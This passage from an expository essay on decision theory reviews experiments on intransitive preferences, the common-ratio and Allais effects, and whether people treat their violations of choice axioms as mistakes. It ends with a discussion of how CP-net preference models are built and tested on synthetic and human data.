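with both integrals running from zero to infinity. If the first probability is never smaller than the second, v cannot be negative. The argument works for any pattern of fluctuations, and it never assumes that preferences are transitive.

The test doesn't necessarily show intransitive preferences in the coffee drinker with three moods, who has a ranking in each mood but whose majority choices form a cycle. Suppose that in any mood the drinker's first choice has a utility of 2, the second 1 and the third 0. In two of the moods, x is one place above y, so the drinker prefers x by 1. In the other mood, y is first and x is last, so the drinker prefers y by 2 and therefore chooses faster. With a short enough deadline, we see only choices of y, and the condition for preferring x fails.

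Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices, and in the other, 30 people each made 200. The test identified a preference for 57% of choices in the first experiment and 77% in the second. Among sets of gambles for which it identified every preference needed to check for a cycle, an average of 19% were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The test also confirmed 19% of the cycles suggested by people's majority choices in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The others could be noise or real cycles.

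Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Without that link, the test can go wrong. If the drinker knows each mood's ranking by heart and answers every question equally fast, they choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time at every speed. Each of these choices meets the test's condition, so the test would indicate a cycle although the drinker always has a ranking. The test could also go wrong if people have a quick impulse to take the larger prize and overcome it only when they stop to think. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found similar results with and without a time limit and in the first and second halves of sessions, which makes tiredness an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a quick impulse.

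The small samples are also a problem, because the proof applies to a person's exact probabilities and each person in the second experiment made only 20 choices per pair. If a guesser's 20 answers are sorted from fastest to slowest and counted in that order, there is about a 35% chance that one of the two options never falls behind, which is enough to satisfy the condition. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times first, which would change this figure somewhat.) A quarter of the sets of three identified in this way would be cyclic, which is more than in either experiment. Few participants would have guessed throughout, but some of the confirmed cycles may well be luck. One cycle that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present as genuine includes a pair on which the person chose 60% to 40%, and a guesser's 20 answers would be at least that uneven half the time.

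The direction of the cycles is better evidence against noise than their number. In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small changes but rejected their combined effect. For example, someone might repeatedly give up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then give up all of the improvement in their chances to get the original prize back. Guessing would not favour this kind of cycle, which runs in the opposite direction from Tversky's.

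Ruling out chance variation also does not show that a person's preferences are cyclic. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles, if real, came from an illusion that made two slightly different pie charts look the same. An illusion present every time would affect the average strength of preference, so the test would not separate it from the preference itself.

### The common-ratio effect

A similar dispute has arisen about a close relative of Allais's problem. Suppose that someone can have 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21 francs. If we divide both chances by four, the choice becomes a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. Under expected utility theory, anyone who takes the 16 francs in the first problem should take the 25% chance in the second, because

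u(16) > 0.8 u(21)

and

0.25 u(16) > 0.2 u(21)

are the same inequality multiplied by different numbers. But many people take the sure amount in the first problem and the riskier gamble in the second. This is the common-ratio effect.

Noise can produce the common-ratio effect because dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with expected utilities as scores, and the safer option's score is 2 higher in the first problem. They choose the safer option 88% of the time in that problem. In the second problem, the gap is only 0.5, so they choose it 62% of the time. If they answer each question once, the chance that they show the common-ratio effect is 0.88 × 0.38, or 33%. The chance of the opposite pattern is 0.12 × 0.62, or 7%. A researcher who compared these figures might reject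 expected utility theory, even though the person departs from it only through noise.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to state amounts of money. In the example above, one could ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 21 francs, and then what prize would make a 25% chance as good as a 20% chance of 21 francs. Under expected utility theory, both answers should be the same. Among 900 online participants, they found that the two valuations did not differ systematically in the direction of the common-ratio effect. They also gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the effect in people whose valuations did not show it.

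But valuations are not a neutral check on choices, since naming an amount can make people give money more weight. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, accept that noise could explain the earlier choice experiments but doubt that errors in valuations cancel out, so they applied the response-time test to choices instead. In their experiment, 115 students in Zurich answered each question 11 times. Three of the problems were like the one above, and three, called common-consequence problems, had the same structure as Allais's. Among students whose preferences the test identified in both versions, the table shows the share who preferred the riskier gamble.

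| Problem | Safer option is certain | Neither option is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first set | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, second set | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, third set | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, first set | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, second set | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, third set | 34% | 53% |

With only 11 answers per question, some of these preferences will be due to chance, but chance should not shift so many students in the same direction. If students followed expected utility theory with the kind of noise described above, each would still choose the safer gamble more than half the time in the second version of a common-ratio problem, but many switched to mostly choosing the riskier one. This is strong evidence that the common-ratio effect in these problems is more than noise. The evidence for the Allais pattern is weaker, since one of the three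 sets shows no effect and the shifts in the other two are much smaller.

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) questions the premise that noise would produce the effect. If people's utility functions change from moment to moment but they always follow expected utility theory, dividing both chances by four never changes what they would choose at a given moment, so noise of this kind creates no spurious effect. The paper also argues that, under expected utility theory, noise alone can make valuations differ between the two versions. It recommends checking whether the majority choice changes between the two problems, which the noise in the example above cannot cause. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse.

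This is a good test for an individual who answers many times. But most earlier studies asked each person only once, so their majorities are counted across people and can change even if everyone follows expected utility theory. Suppose 60% of a group have the preferences in the example above, and the other 40% favour the riskier option by a gap of 10. In the first problem, 53% of the group's choices are for the safer option. In the second, the gaps are smaller, so both sides make more errors, and the safer option's share falls to 40%. The Zurich experiment avoids this difficulty by repeating the questions for each person.

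The results seem to depend heavily on the choice of gambles. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their standard to the choices in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment, the effect and its reverse were equally common, at 10% each. They note that researchers have usually tested the effect with a narrow range of prizes and probabilities, and that even prospect theory often does not predict it outside that range. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of gambles and found patterns that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory explains. Caltech's summary of a talk on the same project describes "small but significant" common-ratio preferences, but common-consequence preferences that run against the Allais pattern. The original team has thus found some support for the common-ratio effect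 after all, while the case for the Allais pattern as a general feature of preferences has weakened.

### An experiment that could decide

In a decisive experiment, researchers would ask each person every question twice in a short session, repeat this over many sessions, and time the answers. They could then apply the true-and-error model and the response-time test to the same people. They would include kinds of gambles known to produce cycles or common-ratio choices, and draw others at random from a wide range of prizes and probabilities so that the results did not depend on their own selection.

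The experiment would also need questions whose true answers are known to form a ranking. For example, participants could judge which of two similar coins is heavier, with the coins chosen so that people contradict themselves as often as they do with the gambles. The rate at which each method found cycles among the coins would show how often it mistakes errors of judgment for cyclic preferences. Collecting more answers would solve this problem only slowly. With 100 answers per pair instead of 20, a guesser would still satisfy the response-time condition about 16% of the time.

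Researchers would use the first half of the sessions to identify people with cyclic preferences and predict which cycles they would repeat in the second half. If these predictions did no better for gambles than for coins, noise would be enough to explain the cycles. If people kept repeating particular cycles among gambles, random error could not explain them. For the common-ratio problems, the same people would also name amounts of money in every session. Some might reliably switch to the riskier gamble when choosing but give matching amounts when valuing. Their preferences would depend on how the researcher asked, and neither set of answers could be dismissed as noise.

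## Whether people regard their departures as mistakes

People can make a choice reliably and still wish they had chosen differently once they see what it implies. If most people who depart from an ordering would correct themselves in this way, the ordering could be a good standard for their choices even though it describes those choices badly. If they would stand by their choices, it is harder to explain why they should follow the axioms.

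The most famous example of a correction comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory. When Allais put his problem to him in Paris in 1952, Savage made the popular pair of choices, which violates independence. On reflection he reversed one of them. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", and that preferences, though subjective, can be in error in a subtle sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote the passage at the head of *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

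The argument for correcting the choice is that the two problems differ only in a payment that is the same whichever gamble a person picks. Allais, however, thought it reasonable to give extra weight to certainty, which only one of the problems offers.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments of this kind against the choices they had made, and few changed their minds. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small. Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. At first, 60 of them violated independence, about half in Allais's direction and half in the opposite one. These 60 read an argument for obeying independence, and 32 then did so. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's pair of choices, and 31 switched to it, while two switched to the opposite violation. At the end, 61 people violated independence, one more than at the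 start, but 50 of them now made Allais's pair of choices.

This is evidence against the idea that people accept independence once they understand it. It is weaker evidence that they reject it, since only 17 people made Allais's choices both before and after reading. Many seem to have had no settled view. They were probably not just deferring to the only advice they were given, since Kruse found in a similar experiment that people were about as likely to switch when they read both arguments.

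### Choosing rules before choosing gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted to follow before showing them any particular gambles. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding both the axiom and what their choices imply. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

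In the first stage, participants saw 18 rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles. Six of the rules were axioms. Three of these were transitivity, independence, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The others were:

- Consistency: always choose the same way between the same two gambles.
- Dominance: take the gamble that gives the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
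- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both does not change the preference.

For each rule, participants decided whether to have the experimenters apply it on their behalf or to choose for themselves. They had a reason to take this seriously, because one decision from the whole experiment, drawn at random at the end, determined each person's payment. Suppose the draw picked transitivity, and the participant then chose gamble A over B and B over C. If they had selected the rule, they played A; otherwise, they first chose between A and C themselves. Selecting a rule meant giving up a choice, which people generally dislike, but it also saved them effort.

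Some people might accept any rule that a researcher offers them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom as a control. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. The researchers also included six meaningless rules to make it harder to notice that each axiom was paired with its opposite. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time.

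In the second stage, participants chose from 33 menus of gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked as likely to produce violations. People who had selected an axiom as a rule they wanted to follow violated it at 30% of the opportunities, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, with an explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

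| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All** | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

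The overall figures depend on how many questions Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about each axiom. Dominance accounts for over 40% of the conflicts and has the lowest rate of correction. If every axiom counted equally, the share of conflicts in which people changed their choices would be about 57%.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Dominance was the most popular axiom, selected by 90% of participants, and it is hard to think of a good reason to violate it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the three axioms with the fewest corrections all involve mixing gambles together, so people may not have understood what they had done wrong. They may also have been tired. When a version of the experiment gave people more conflicts to review, they left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. Others may have wanted to follow the rule in general but make an exception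 for a particular gamble.

### Correcting a mistake or obeying a rule

People may also change their choices only because a researcher has pointed out that they broke a rule. The control rules provide a check on this. When choices conflicted with a control rule, people changed the choices in 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%, so obedience cannot explain the overall result, though it might explain the results for some of the axioms. People who had selected the opposite of dominance changed their choices to fit it in 7 of 16 conflicts, a higher rate than for dominance itself, even though this meant switching to a plainly worse gamble.

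The results for independence are no stronger evidence that people regard their departures as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as they were to give up independence. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Careful thinkers do not seem to generally correct their choices as Savage did.

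In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom, without giving more weight to people with many violations. People corrected their choices significantly more often for an axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This does not show that people stand by their violations of the other four. Consistency had the highest correction rate of all, but so few participants selected its opposite that it produced only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison.

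Bayle and colleagues then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. Of these, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected two rules that contradict each other. Participants who had selected and violated the axiom corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the result replicates. But these participants left most of their violations uncorrected, even though the axiom is one of the two with the best support.

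Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found that people corrected themselves much more. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, showed them their conflicting choices, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. A few weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Among them, intransitive patterns fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%, and other inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

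Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that students could have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers. To see how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it, the researchers also asked about choices that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent ones. They were therefore responding to the inconsistency, though perhaps to please the researchers. The one exception was an axiom that a choice should not depend on outcomes that might have happened but did not. Students became no more consistent with this axiom, but if they had only wanted to look consistent, they should have corrected these choices too.

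### Violations that people keep

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had first endorsed the axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought this made violations look too much like mistakes, and that axioms might look more attractive beside absurd control rules than alone. They dropped the control rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and had everyone review all their choices, whether or not they had violated an axiom. They tested transitivity, consistency, dominance and branch independence, but not independence or independence of irrelevant alternatives.

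They also showed 237 students in Bonn what both gambles would pay on the same random draw. Comparing payoffs this way can give people a reason to choose in a cycle, as in one of the study's sets of gambles.

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| G | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| H | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates to miss out might take G over F, because F could leave them with €5 when G would have paid €14. They might also take H over G, because G could leave them with €3 instead of €9, and F over H, because H could leave them with €9 instead of €24. They can defend each choice, although the three choices form a cycle.

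Without the control rules, fewer people selected the axioms. Dominance was still popular at 83%, but transitivity fell to 68%, consistency to 54% and branch independence to 40%. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person ended up neither endorsing nor obeying it. A quarter of the 948 cases (237 students with four axioms each) fit one of these descriptions, and about 70% of those were intentional, including 73% of those for transitivity. Dominance was the only axiom for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

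Herweg and colleagues could individually classify fewer than half of the students. Of those they classified, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% violated them intentionally. The last group is 55 people, or 23% of all participants.

"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. In about 70% of them, the person selected the axiom neither at the start nor at the end. Some of these people may reject the axiom, but others may agree with it and still prefer to make their own choices. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is therefore about people who never endorsed the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them no chance to revise their choices, while Herweg and colleagues treat them as rejecting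 the axiom if they kept violating it.

Fear of missing out does not seem to be the reason either. Another 112 students saw the same gambles but could not tell which payments went together, and 83% of their classifiable violations of transitivity were still intentional. The experiment shows that many people leave a violation in place after seeing it, but it does not explain why they do so.

### Mistakes in valuing gambles

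People cannot correct mistakes they do not notice, so Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for mistakes without asking people to judge their own choices. He had them value sets of 100 boxes containing money. Some sets were lotteries, which paid the amount in one box picked at random, and others, which Oprea calls mirrors, paid the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at anything else is an error whatever one's attitude to risk.

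Participants made the errors that prospect theory would predict if the mirrors were gambles. They overvalued sets in which few boxes held money and undervalued sets in which most did, and with losses they did the reverse. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average payout when valuing lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things and is poor evidence of people's tastes for risk.

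Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reply that many participants misunderstood the mirrors. In their reanalysis, 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and this group accounted for the similarity between how mirrors and lotteries were valued. Among the rest, the median value given to a mirror was at or close to the correct one.

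Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors became much rarer as participants received feedback. He also shows that, among people who had answered every question correctly, the average valuation was still wrong in the direction of prospect theory. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the median valuation was close to correct but roughly three quarters of the wrong valuations were wrong in the same direction, which moved the average. Some people who understand the payment rule evidently do make these errors, but the data give much less reason to think that most do.

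Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the role of misunderstanding more directly. They gave people choices like those in the common-ratio problems, such as between a sure sum and some chance of $30, and riskless versions in which people multiplied $30 by a fraction to find out what they would receive. People chose the safer option 17 percentage points more often when it was certain than when both options were risky. The riskless versions produced a similar gap of 14 points, which on its own would support Oprea.

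Other participants had to write down the chance and size of each payment before they chose. In riskless tasks where they did this correctly, they took the larger sum 97% of the time. In risky tasks, the common-ratio gap was 15 points among people who had described the options correctly and 8 points among those who had not. Misunderstanding what the gambles pay therefore does not explain the effect. The similarity between risky and riskless choices may even reflect people's real attitudes to risk, because someone who mistakes a riskless task for a gamble will apply those attitudes to it.

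These descriptions cannot prove that the remaining choices are what people want. In the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly. Asking people how confident they are cannot prove what they want either. The common-ratio effect was larger among confident choices, and people often gave a low rating because their gamble might not pay off, not because they thought they had chosen badly.

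### Whether revising a choice reveals a preference

Even when people say they made a mistake and correct it, they may be forming a preference rather than returning to one they already had. Slovic argued that people often form preferences when they answer a question for the first time.

Suppose the coffee drinker prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, but decides that their preferences ought to be transitive. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a ranking, with a different cup on top each time. Reversing the first gives y, z, x; reversing the second gives z, x, y; and reversing the third gives x, y, z. The drinker may be quite sure that something was wrong with the three answers, yet there may be no fact about which one was mistaken. Savage was in a similar position, since he could have satisfied independence by reversing either of his choices.

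Benjamin and colleagues assume that revised choices are closer to what a person would want after thinking carefully and without making errors, but they do not claim to uncover a hidden ranking. They estimate that reconsideration removed 70% of the random variation in students' choices and did not systematically raise or lower the amount of risk students took. We would expect this result if students already had preferences and were removing errors from them, but also if they had been undecided and then settled on different answers, some towards more risk and others towards less.

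As with practice in markets, researchers could tell these possibilities apart by varying which of a cycle's three answers they ask about first and checking whether people still reach the same ranking. Humphrey and Kruse's results suggest that many people would fail such a test for independence, because a short argument changed the choices of more than a third of those who read one.

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote afterwards that their rule-breaking choices had been "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person seems to have used the rule to settle choices they had found hard, which is sensible but different from correcting an error.

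## What data a preference model should be built and tested on

Some researchers choose a preference model because its axioms look reasonable and a computer can work with it quickly. Others check whether it predicts choices that people have already made, such as a shop's sales. Others run controlled experiments, in which the researcher decides what people choose between. In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argue that the first two approaches are not enough, and that researchers must also test their models in experiments on people. They want psychologists and AI researchers to design these experiments together, and they name three mistakes that researchers risk if they rely on existing data alone.

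Cleaning the data can introduce bias. Suppose 1,000 people guess when asked to choose between each pair of three options. About 250 of them will choose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a researcher deletes these people as careless, the choices of each remaining person will fit a ranking, and a model that assumes transitivity will pass its test even though nobody had a preference.

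A preference model built from past choices can mistake correlation for cause. In *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) imagine a sandwich vendor whose delivery robot picks each subscriber's lunch from a limited daily selection, based on their past choices. Suppose the fish sandwich has always come without mayonnaise and every other sandwich with it. A subscriber who always takes the fish may love fish or hate mayonnaise. Both explanations fit all the past choices, but they predict different choices once the vendor puts mayonnaise on the fish. The vendor could test which is right by offering the subscriber fish with and without mayonnaise.

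The remaining mistake is to test a model in a different context from the one that produced its data. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith cite a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated the same ten a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking. Ten items make 45 pairs, and one mismatched pair was presumably enough to count, so many people's ratings may have broadly agreed with their rankings. Still, a model that perfectly reproduced everyone's ranking would get the order of most people's ratings at least partly wrong.

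### A CP-net for a meal

CP-nets, short for conditional preference networks, are among the models that computer scientists have most wanted to test in this way. A CP-net is a compact diagram of a person's preferences about each feature of the options, other things being equal, and these preferences may depend on other features. Compactness matters because even ten features with two values each make 1,024 options, too many to ask a person to rank. Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, adds that a CP-net is small enough to keep on the user's own machine and that its rules can explain a recommendation, but knew of no commercial product that used one.

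Suppose a diner is choosing a main course, a wine and a dessert, and gives these rules:

- I prefer fish to meat.
- With fish I prefer white wine to red, and with meat I prefer red to white.
- I prefer cake to ice cream.

The first rule compares only menus with the same wine and dessert. In the diagram, each feature has its own small table of preferences. An arrow runs from the main course to the wine because the preferred wine depends on the main course, but dessert has no arrows.

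If we leave dessert aside, the rules give a complete ranking of the four meals:

1. Fish with white is better than fish with red, by the wine rule.
2. Fish with red is better than meat with red, by the rule for main courses.
3. Meat with red is better than meat with white, by the wine rule.

The second step means that the diner would rather have fish with the wrong wine than meat with the right one. They never said this explicitly, but it follows from preferring fish to meat whatever the wine.

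Adding dessert gives eight menus and 28 pairs. In 12 pairs the menus differ in only one feature, so a single rule ranks them. Another 10 pairs are ranked by a chain of rules, like the one that puts fish with white above meat with red in the list. The rules leave the other six pairs unranked. In each, one menu has the better combination of main course and wine, and the other has the better dessert. For example, the rules do not rank fish, white wine and ice cream against fish, red wine and cake, because the diner has not told us whether they would accept the wrong wine to get cake. Of the 40,320 possible strict rankings of the eight menus, 14 fit the diner's rules.

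*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) extends CP-nets with statements about which features matter more. If the diner adds that the main course is more important than dessert, this settles four of the six undecided pairs. In each of the other two, one menu has the right wine but not cake, and the other has cake but the wrong wine. The diner can settle these, and so complete the ranking, by adding that wine is also more important than dessert. We can find the best menu (fish, white wine and cake) without these statements, but if the kitchen cannot serve it, we need them to know which compromise the diner would prefer.

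### Choices that would refute it

The diner's net would be wrong if they reliably chose meat with red wine over fish with red wine when the dessert was the same. A single choice could be a slip, so a researcher would have to repeat the question and allow for chance, as in the tests of transitivity.

A diner who chooses this way can still be consistent. Someone who cares mainly that the wine suits the food might rank fish with white first, then meat with red, meat with white, and fish with red. This ranking is complete and transitive. But the preferred wine depends on the main course and the preferred main course depends on the wine, so the CP-net would need arrows in both directions. Researchers usually forbid such loops because a CP-net with loops can imply cyclic preferences. Of the 24 strict rankings of four meals, 8 need a loop. Evidence that people have rankings therefore doesn't show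 that a CP-net without loops can describe those rankings.

Choices between pairs that the net leaves undecided are harder to use, because it takes at least two of them to contradict the net. Suppose the diner chooses fish, white wine and ice cream over fish, red wine and cake, and then chooses meat, white wine and cake over fish, white wine and ice cream. The net leaves both pairs undecided, but it ranks fish, red wine and cake above meat, white wine and cake. That ranking and the diner's two choices form a cycle.

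Researchers therefore have to decide whether a good fit requires the net to imply every choice, to be compatible with all the choices together, or only to contradict none of them individually. Under the last standard, a net with no rules would fit any data. Siler also points out that an undecided pair can have several meanings. The person may have no preference, or may have one that the researcher doesn't know or the model can't express. A forced choice between the two menus would not show which of these is true.

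Working out which of two options a large net ranks higher can take a long chain of rules. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It becomes easy if every feature has two values and depends on at most one other, so Allen, Siler and Goldsmith limit their method to such nets. Ease of computation is a good reason for a programmer to prefer these nets, but it isn't evidence that a diner's choice of wine never depends on both the main course and the dessert.

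### Why researchers test on invented preferences

Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, write that real data on preferences are messy, hard to collect reliably and often not public, and that none exist for CP-nets. Researchers therefore often use synthetic data. They generate nets at random, treat each as a simulated person, and have a computer make the choices the net implies. They then check whether a learning algorithm can recover the net from those choices.

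Siler did this with 100 random nets of ten features. Each simulated person made between 5 and 80 choices, always taking the best option available after some features had been fixed. The algorithm usually predicted the person's other preferences worse than an unrelated random net did when it had few choices to learn from. It came close to the true net when it had many choices from restricted menus.

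Synthetic data have the advantage that the right answer is known. With human data, a poor result could mean either that the algorithm had failed or that the person had no CP-net to find. Synthetic data also show that a good fit can mislead. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith generated sets of 100 comparisons and made between 4% and 16% of them unreliable to imitate human error. The nets their algorithm learned were usually consistent with more of the comparisons than the original nets that generated the data, perhaps partly because a pair that a net leaves undecided counts as consistent. The algorithm may also have fitted some of the errors. The learned nets did worse than the originals on the stricter measure of how many comparisons a net implies.

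Generating the nets fairly is difficult. Suppose a programmer generates random nets with two features by tossing a coin to decide whether to draw an arrow between them, then filling in the tables at random. Half the nets will have no arrow. In half of the others, the dependent feature will have the same preferred value in both rows of its table, so the arrow makes no difference. Three quarters of the nets will thus have no real dependence between the features, compared with a third of the 12 possible nets. An algorithm that worked only when features were independent would look much better on this sample than on a fair one.

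Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues found a method for generating CP-nets at random that makes every possible net equally likely. This is difficult because the number of possible nets grows very fast with the number of features. *Counting, Ranking, and Randomly Generating CP-nets*, by Allen, Goldsmith and Mattei, reports 488 nets for three features, 481,776 for four and more than 157 billion for five. The method removes the bias from claims about the average net, but there is no reason to expect people's preferences to be spread evenly over all possible nets. More importantly, every simulated person has a CP-net because the researcher assigned one, so synthetic data cannot show that real people have them.

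### What diners mean by preferring fish

*A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (da Silva Neves and Kaci, 2009) tested whether people's preferences fit the "other things equal" reading that CP-nets use. Thirty psychology students in Toulouse imagined they were in a restaurant and ranked eight menus, each combining fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. They then made 31 pairwise comparisons, 28 between menus and three between the two values of a feature, such as fish and meat.

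Da Silva Neves and Kaci extracted between three and seven general statements, such as "I prefer fish to meat", from each student's comparisons. They ranked the menus under four readings of these statements and compared the results with the student's own ranking. Lower values are better for both distances in the table.

| Reading | Meaning of "I prefer fish to meat" | Inconsistent | Distance from favourite menu | Distance over whole ranking |
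|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every fish menu beats every meat menu | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Other things equal | A fish menu beats the same menu with meat | 36.6% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Optimistic | Some fish menu beats every meat menu | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |
| Pessimistic | Some meat menu is worse than every fish menu | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |

They conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two. The first two columns of results support this, but the last does not. Only 19 students' data could be used to assess the whole ranking. Over that ranking, the "other things equal" reading has the lowest distance, though the differences are small.

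A reading can also score well on distance from the favourite menu simply by producing many ties. In an example from da Silva Neves and Kaci, the optimistic and pessimistic readings each sort the eight menus into three levels, and the "other things equal" reading sorts them into five. A menu picked at random would be 1.1 levels from the top on average in either three-level ranking, and 2.0 levels in the five-level one.

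The reported rates of inconsistency are strange. They are 10% on the strong reading, where every fish menu beats every meat menu, and 36.6% on the "other things equal" reading, where each fish menu only has to beat the same menu with meat. Any ranking that satisfies a set of statements on the strong reading also satisfies them on the "other things equal" reading, so the second rate should never be higher than the first. Either the procedure measured something other than whether a ranking existed, or there is a mistake in the figures. In any case, the test is easier for the optimistic and pessimistic readings, because they are the least demanding of the four.

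The study also left out every answer of "equal" or "incomparable", the kind of cleaning that Allen and colleagues warned about in 2015. All this makes it weak evidence against CP-nets. But it does raise the question of what people mean when they state a preference, which axioms cannot answer. The diner who wants the wine to suit the food could truthfully say "I prefer fish to meat", because fish with white is their favourite meal. But the statement is true of them only on the optimistic reading. A CP-net built from it would wrongly predict that they prefer fish with red to meat with red.

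### People who drew their own networks

Computer scientists have often assumed that people can write down their own CP-nets once someone explains what these are. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith note that psychologists doubt this, because people's reported preferences often do not match their choices.

Ζήτης (2018), in the Greek master's thesis *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, had 12 people draw CP-nets with a computer program and then choose between pictures that differed in the same features. Each person answered 380 questions about 190 pairs of pictures, so each pair seems to have come up twice. Across all 12 people, the analysis kept 1,967 pairs as valid, or about 86%, apparently because the person had answered them consistently.

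The nets made no prediction for 63% of these pairs. For the rest, they predicted the person's choice correctly in 441 pairs and wrongly in 289. That is about 60% correct, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Results varied widely, from 48% for one person to 84% for another. If the analysis did drop inconsistent answers, the nets would probably have done worse on the full data.

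A low score could mean that these people's preferences do not fit a CP-net, or that they fit one but the people could not draw it. Ζήτης suspects that some did not understand how to connect the features. The experiment tested the model and the drawing method together, so we cannot tell which caused the low scores.

Learning the net from choices avoids the drawing problem. Michael and Papageorgiou describe *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* as the first empirical study of an algorithm that does this. According to Ζήτης, Papageorgiou's thesis found that such algorithms predicted synthetic choices well but people's choices much less well. When the same people took part a second time, they did not make the same choices. Predictions improved when Papageorgiou kept only the answers on which people had been consistent. This would be expected if the inconsistent answers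 were errors, but also if people had no settled preference about those pictures. A model that fits only the consistent answers may describe only the easy choices.

### Designing a better experiment

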